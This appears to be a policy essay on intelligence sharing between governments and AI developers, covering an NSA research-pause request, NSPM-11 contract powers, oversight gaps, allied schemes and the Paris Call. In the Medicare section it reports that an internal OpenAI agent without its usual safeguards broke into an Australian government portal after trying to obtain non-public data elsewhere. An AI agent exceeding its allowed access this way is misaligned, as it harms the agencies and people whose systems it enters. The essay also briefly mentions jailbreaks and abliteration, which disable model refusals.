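On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration requested a pause, but says it was unclear whether every developer had agreed. He adds that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

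The companies replied in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They neither confirmed nor denied the request and announced no pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

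Three days later the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", in the statement quoted by Lotz. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presents the denial as a response to the reports about cryptography. But the NSA did not address whether it had asked for a pause. The *Times* report and the denial could both be true, because an agency could request a halt in one small field and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

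Such a request may have been sensible. If foreign spies can get into the developers' networks, it is safer to have fewer people producing code-breaking methods there. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a developer could not easily tell whether the agency wanted to keep a weakness from China or to use it first.

### Contracts under section 3(b)

A week before the June order, Trump had given agencies another power over developers. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Under one of these policies, companies must not be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval. An agency can end a contract for default, when the company has broken its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault.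 The instruction also applies to subcontractors.

Anthropic's two restrictions may or may not breach these policies. They were promises in a contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Pentagon renewed the company's designation around the time Trump signed the memorandum.

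An agency head can exempt a company for up to a year if national security requires it, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the listed reasons. Suppose a developer sells the NSA both software and regular analysis of suspicious accounts. The agency could stop buying the software and keep buying the analysis. It would still get useful warnings, but the developer would know that its remaining contract depended on how much the agency valued its reports. The developer would then have good reason to send many reports and to leave out anything that made its own security look bad.

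Section 3(b) does not affect sharing without a contract, such as a report to CISA. The NSA's partnerships may not need a contract either. But the exemptions are hard for outsiders to monitor. The agency head must report each one to two White House aides within 30 days, and the White House did not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

### Did developers stop sharing?

Hersman wrote in July that trust between government and AI companies was "running low". Two weeks after the June order, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that developers might become wary of showing off their most capable models. This was reasonable, because Anthropic had lost the use of its best product after another company's security finding reached the government.

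The large developers nevertheless kept talking to officials. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give it threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported the weaknesses in encryption, even though few findings were more likely to prompt government intervention. Officials later said both companies received the CIA's briefings.

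This shows that sharing can survive serious conflict, but it is weaker evidence that the sharing is frank. Anthropic published its promises on the day it regained permission to sell its newest model, so outsiders cannot tell how freely it made them. Hiding a discovery about internet encryption would also be very risky for a company, since someone else might find the same weakness. Small matters, such as a near miss on a server or doubts about an employee, are a better test of frankness. If a company stopped mentioning them, the agency would not know to ask.

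### Who decides which companies to warn?

NSPM-11 sets no criteria for choosing partners, so the agencies choose them at their own discretion. Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had a formal duty to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty does not cover the theft of model weights.

If the NSA learned that a foreign service was trying to bribe staff at two developers, and warned only the one whose models it used, the other might never find out. If it did, it could complain to Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside. It would struggle in court, because NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights and judges rarely order agencies to release secrets. It would also have no procedure similar to the formal protest a company can file after losing a bid for a federal contract.

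The agency might have had a good reason to warn only one company, such as a source who would be in danger if both reacted at once. It could record that reason at the time and list the companies it had considered. An inspector could then check whether developers that had quarrelled with the administration received fewer warnings. The reported CIA briefings suggest that agencies have not cut Anthropic off, but nobody has published enough to compare its treatment with OpenAI's.

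### Who checks intelligence that a company cannot verify?

The Pentagon's backdoor claim did not hold up when a court examined it, but that took six months. Anthropic could check the danger alleged in June much faster because it saw a demonstration of the jailbreak and could try the same task on other models. By the evening of 12 June, it knew that publicly available models could find the same flaws, but it still had to take Fable and Mythos offline.

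Intelligence about people is much harder to test. If an agency warns a developer that one of its engineers works for a foreign service, the developer may dismiss him. An innocent engineer and a real spy would both leave quietly, so nobody would learn whether the warning was right. Government employees who lose a security clearance can usually appeal and see at least a summary of the reasons, but the engineer might not even know he had been accused.

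The agency could reduce this risk by stating how confident it is and whether more than one source supports the claim. A second team of analysts could review the evidence before the company does anything irreversible. In the meantime, the company could move the engineer to work without access to model weights, which would protect the model while letting him keep his job.

For technical claims, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

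- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone else discover it?

Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score on the first question, based on Anthropic's evidence. It might score higher on effort, since Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would not specify what score justifies withdrawing a model, and the companies have an interest in setting that threshold high. CAISI could check the scores independently. It tested Fable's old and new safeguards in June and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

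### Commercial advantage and valued partners

A company can gain by reporting a rival's weakness. Amazon sells its own AI models, and its researchers' findings led to two Anthropic models being withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted this, and it lost business too, because it also sells access to Claude. But Amazon told Fox Business that it keeps its security discussions with governments private, so outsiders have little evidence for judging its motives.

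Developers could also misuse the warnings they receive. If an agency told one developer that a chip supplier had planted spies in its customers' data centres, that developer could quietly switch suppliers and leave its rivals exposed. The agency could prevent this by warning every customer, but only if it knew who they were. It would also have to record who received each warning and investigate suspiciously well-timed decisions. Nothing public suggests that any agency does this.

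Agencies may be too lenient as well as too harsh. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" three days before he moved to blacklist the company. An agency that depends on a model may hesitate to expose the developer's poor security, because a scandal could end its access to the model. Government testers could also come to depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic has promised to give them substantial computing power and to place its staff alongside them. This would help a small testing office do better work, but the office would risk losing that support if it annoyed Anthropic.

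VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials and companies handled the cryptography findings. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. If the NSA delayed one company's model and let through a rival's with the same weakness, neither company would know enough to complain.

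### What Congress, inspectors, courts and the public can see

None of the three disputes came to light through an official report. Trump and Hegseth announced the blacklisting on social media, Anthropic disclosed the June order, and journalists' sources revealed the cryptography request. Partial secrecy also causes problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government named the affected encryption standards. Without that information, people online spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster.

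Courts can force the government to explain itself, as Lin did, but only if the government takes a formal step and somebody sues. An informal request gives a company nothing to challenge in court. The law behind the June order also exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. Judges who can hear a case may still defer to the military. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, describing Anthropic's loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

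Congress's intelligence committees can see much more. The law requires the president to keep them informed about intelligence activities, so they could ask the NSA for a list of its partners and every request it has made to a developer. But their members could not discuss most of the answers publicly. Other committees oversee the Commerce Department, so no single committee would naturally follow a case like the June order from the first intelligence report to the last phone call.

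Inspectors general have similar access within their own agencies, where they can read classified files and interview staff. But the NSA's inspector general would see only part of a dispute that also involved the Commerce Department and the White House. Their independence is also in some doubt because Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

### Would the proposed remedies have changed anything?

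Supporters of sharing have suggested several safeguards. Hersman's fusion centre would include a firewall against punishment and shared governance. Independent inspectors could also audit the exchange, and agencies could publish statistics about it. The table gives estimates of what each safeguard would have changed.

| Remedy | Pentagon designation | June order | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
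| Firewall | Nothing, since the dispute was about contract terms | Might have blocked the order, if the findings had come through a protected channel | Probably nothing, because a request is not a penalty |
| Shared governance | Little | Could have given both sides the same facts before the shutdown | Clearer terms, but perhaps more NSA influence over research |
| Audits | Could have exposed the weak justification sooner | Could have established who refused what, but only afterwards | Could have confirmed whether the NSA applied pressure |
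| Published statistics | Nothing | Nothing | Could have shown that agencies make such requests |

The firewall would have made the biggest difference in June, though perhaps not for the better. If Amazon had reported a jailbreak that let anyone shut down a power grid, officials would have needed to act on it, whatever channel the report came through. A better rule would let officials act on a report of serious danger but forbid them to use it in a contract dispute or an unrelated investigation.

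Shared governance suits the June case better. Anthropic compared Fable with other models within hours, so a joint team could probably have done the same before the Commerce Department sent its letter. The two sides might still have disagreed about withdrawing Fable, but they would have worked from the same results. However, officials who work beside a company's staff every day may find it harder to act against the company when they should.

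Audits would help answer all four accountability questions, because an inspector could compare warnings across companies, review the intelligence behind them and look for favours. Audits are slow, though, and would mainly help by making officials and companies more careful beforehand. Statistics take fewer resources to produce but reveal less. With so few leading developers, even a total of three requests in a year might let readers guess which companies had received them.

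Unlike these remedies, an earlier hearing might have prevented the Pentagon's designation. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its memo and waited for a reply, the company could have challenged the backdoor claim in March. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". In an emergency, officials could act first, then give written evidence within two days and face an independent review within a week. Such a rule might well have shortened the 18-day shutdown.

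Congress could require agencies to log every request that a developer delay a model or limit its research, and to send the log to the intelligence committees. A hearing would not help with informal requests, because officials who only ask for a pause have made no decision they would need to defend. Companies should be able to add their own account of each request, including whether they felt free to refuse.

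## Should sharing extend to allies and smaller developers?

Most of the channels described so far connect American agencies with a few large American companies. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, Mistral develops its models in Paris, and the hostile servers in the earlier example were in the Netherlands. Foreign spies can also learn a lot from a start-up or university laboratory that receives no warnings.

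### Britain's schemes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps companies defend their networks and is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications. One British organisation therefore does work that the United States divides between CISA and the NSA. In principle, it could both hold a list of hostile servers and take a developer's call about a suspicious login.

The NCSC's main scheme for working with companies is Industry 100. Employees of private firms work at the centre from one day a week to one day a month. They need security clearance, and their employers keep paying them. The NCSC counted 160 participants in October 2025, some of whom had helped to develop its system for sharing indicators. The NCSC mentions expertise in AI but does not name any AI developers that take part.

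This is a scaled-down version of the staff rotation in Hersman's fusion centre. A developer's engineer would learn how foreign services operate and whom to call in an emergency.

NCSC's *Cyber League* describes a more flexible group for threat analysts. Their employers must have a prominent role in British cybersecurity, so Google would qualify more easily than a company that only makes models. IT Pro's *Inside the NCSC’s plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team* reports that participants must pass security checks and must have lived in the UK for the past five years. An Indian engineer who had lived in London for six years would meet the residence rule, whereas Hersman expects her centre's cleared group to include only US citizens.

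The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, works with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Google DeepMind has also agreed to exchange technical information with the institute, including on "emerging security risks". The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the British science department (DSIT), lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. Exchanging personal data requires a separate agreement, so Google could not use the memorandum to hand over a suspected spy's account records.

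The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings GCHQ and the NCSC together with universities and companies. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes research on threats to and from AI, and help for start-ups that sell security products. It does not describe a service that warns developers about current attackers.

Britain therefore has plenty of contact between officials and companies but no published counterpart to the NSA partnerships, though British agencies may warn developers privately. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that in October the government was still considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

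### The European Union and Australia

The EU has stronger reporting rules than Britain but much less intelligence to share. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and it has no equivalent of the NSA. Its Intelligence and Situation Centre writes assessments, mainly for officials, from material that national agencies choose to send. The AI Office receives incident reports from developers, but its job is enforcing the AI Act, not counterintelligence.

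A European developer would therefore get most of its help from its own government. In France, Mistral could turn to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, or to DGSI, the domestic intelligence service. Any start-up can read the short, anonymised accounts that DGSI publishes of foreign attempts to obtain French companies' secrets. EU law requires cloud companies and data centres to report significant cyber incidents to national authorities and encourages companies to exchange threat information, but it does not treat AI developers as a separate sector.

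The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which combines foreign intelligence with network defence, runs a platform that automatically exchanges indicators of general cyber threats with its partners. Laws passed in 2024 also limit how officials can use what companies voluntarily tell ASD about an incident, so that regulators cannot easily use it against those companies.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | Authority |
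|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 100 (UK) | Cleared staff from private firms | Expertise, with access to NCSC teams | Voluntary |
| AI Security Institute agreements (UK) | Leading developers | Findings about models and their safeguards | Voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident reports, sent to the office | AI Act |
| ASD's platform (Australia) | Organisations that join as partners | Technical indicators, in both directions | Voluntary, with limits on use in law |

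None of these arrangements appears designed to give AI developers regular intelligence about attempts to steal their models. Australia's exchange also did not help when a developer's own software carried out the intrusion.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

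| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had the warning, but the prime minister's office did not |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42am on a Thursday to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it the next afternoon, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The warning took four more days to reach the prime minister's office and the official who coordinates national responses to cyber incidents. The Democratic National Committee's help desk had similarly mishandled the FBI's warning.

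Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

Reporting laws usually require the victim to report, but Services Australia had not noticed the break-in and so could not report it. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the 29 days would have shrunk to three. A named contact in Canberra might have cut the last nine days to one. Together these changes would have cut the total from 92 days to about 58. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the rest.

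The case is an imperfect guide to foreign threats. OpenAI was reporting its own failure, so it may have acted more slowly than it would have if reporting a Chinese hacking group. But if it had caught such a group using its models to enter the same portal, it would still have had to work out whom to tell.

### The case for an allied network

Attackers often work through several countries, and no single government can monitor or act in all of them. In the earlier example, Dutch police could seize the forty servers more easily than an American agency could, and Dutch intelligence might know more about the unit that rented them. In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and warned the Americans when the group attacked the State Department.

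Developers also have staff and computers abroad. If a foreign intelligence service tried to recruit a Google DeepMind researcher in London, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, would be more likely to notice than the FBI. OpenAI announced data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. A company that stores model weights in another country needs someone there to warn it if a technician has been bribed.

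Some of the connections between governments already exist. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for better information sharing, including through the secure channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain also has agreements with the United States and Australia, but they mainly cover understanding and testing models. The Australian agreement dates from May, a month before the Medicare breach. That May, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the country's AI Safety Institute as still being set up.

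### The case against

Each additional country that receives intelligence increases the risk to its source. In the invented Ohio case, five people knew the date of the planned theft. If the agency shared its report with three allies and ten officials in each read it, 30 more people could leak it. Dutch officials were reportedly angry after Americans told journalists that an ally had helped them against the Russian hackers.

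Allied intelligence can also be harder to use. By long-standing convention, an agency must get an ally's permission before sharing the ally's intelligence. If the source in the Ohio case worked for the British, the NSA would need British approval before warning the developer, with only two weeks left. The agencies could agree in advance on standard wording for such warnings, but the British would still want to be consulted if their source was in danger.

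Export controls are another barrier to sharing, even between allies. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to British and Canadian citizens as well as Chinese ones.

Allies also compete commercially. France wants Mistral to succeed, and the CIA's reported briefings were partly meant to keep American companies ahead. If American officials told French officials about a weakness in OpenAI's defences, OpenAI might worry that they would tell Mistral. The French could have the same worry about sharing information with American officials.

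These objections are strongest for secret reports about individual spies, and much weaker for hostile addresses or descriptions of an attacker's methods. Governments could share the addresses and descriptions widely, while each national agency handled the most sensitive warnings to companies on its own territory. A warning about a data centre in Norway would then go to a few Norwegian counterintelligence officers rather than to every member of a sharing network.

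### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone.

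The declaration's signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. Governments could warn other governments, companies could warn other companies, or governments and companies could warn each other. Both the Medicare breach and a theft of model weights would plausibly be covered.

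But the declaration does not set a deadline, name any contacts or protect companies that report. The signatories promised only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover. An OpenAI employee who discovered another Medicare breach tomorrow would still have to work out whom to tell. Governments made a firmer promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which could help if a company withheld such a discovery for 29 days.

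*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The alerts would therefore lack a commitment from the US government, which probably knows the most about attempts to spy on American developers. Only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed. China's absence would make it easier to share warnings about Chinese hackers, but also means that nobody has promised to report an accident at a Chinese laboratory. Australia is also missing from both lists, despite its recent experience.

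### Start-ups, universities and open-weight developers

A small developer can be a target itself or a route to a larger one. A start-up that builds a product on Claude holds an API key to Anthropic's service, and a distiller who steals the key can send questions that appear to come from an honest customer. A foreign intelligence service might try to recruit university researchers years before they join a leading company.

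Smaller developers can use much of the same intelligence, but they need it in a simpler form. A start-up with one part-time security engineer may not have time to check forty IP addresses against its logs, but it can act on a message telling it to replace its keys because attackers are stealing them through a particular program. Agencies could also send the addresses to cloud companies, which could check them for thousands of customers at once.

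Public assessments help with longer-term decisions. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, for instance, is free to read and examines AI-enabled threats up to 2028. Universities may need a more direct approach, such as the briefing that the heads of MI5 and the NCSC gave the leaders of 24 British universities in April 2024 on foreign states' attempts to obtain their research.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal its weights after release. Until then, the developer still has to protect its weights, training data and staff. An attacker who secretly altered the training data could affect everyone who later used the model. After release, criminals could post a tampered copy under a similar name, and the developer would want to know so that it could warn users.

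Developers of open-weight models depend on outside information to learn about misuse. Anthropic could investigate the hacking group GTG-1002 because the hackers used its service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, its developer would have had no logs to examine. A government investigating the attacks might be the first to discover which model the hackers had used. The developer could not recall the copies, but if told, it could strengthen the safeguards in its next version. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

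#### Does a small circle give its members an advantage?

Agencies have good reasons to give some secret warnings only to the leading developers, which have the most valuable models and can afford staff with security clearances. But those developers then receive a service that their competitors may have to buy or do without. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might reasonably prefer the one that gets warnings from the NSA, even if the other has a better model.

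This advantage could also reinforce itself. A large developer sees more attacks, so it has more to offer in exchange for intelligence. The contributors-only rule that encouraged sharing in the three-company example would exclude a start-up that had nothing to report yet. The start-up would then have less help detecting attacks, and so less to contribute later.

The effect is probably modest for most start-ups, which can read public advisories and buy commercial threat intelligence. It would be more serious if a warning concerned something everyone used. Suppose an agency discovers that a foreign service has hidden malicious code in a free program for training models, and tells only the six largest American developers. They remove the program, while hundreds of smaller companies and universities keep running it.

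The agency could justify delaying a warning for a few days if it needed time to trace the attackers or prepare a fix. After that, everyone who used the software should get the warning, whether or not they had ever shared one themselves. The agency could keep its source and the name of the foreign service secret, since a start-up would only need to know which version to remove.
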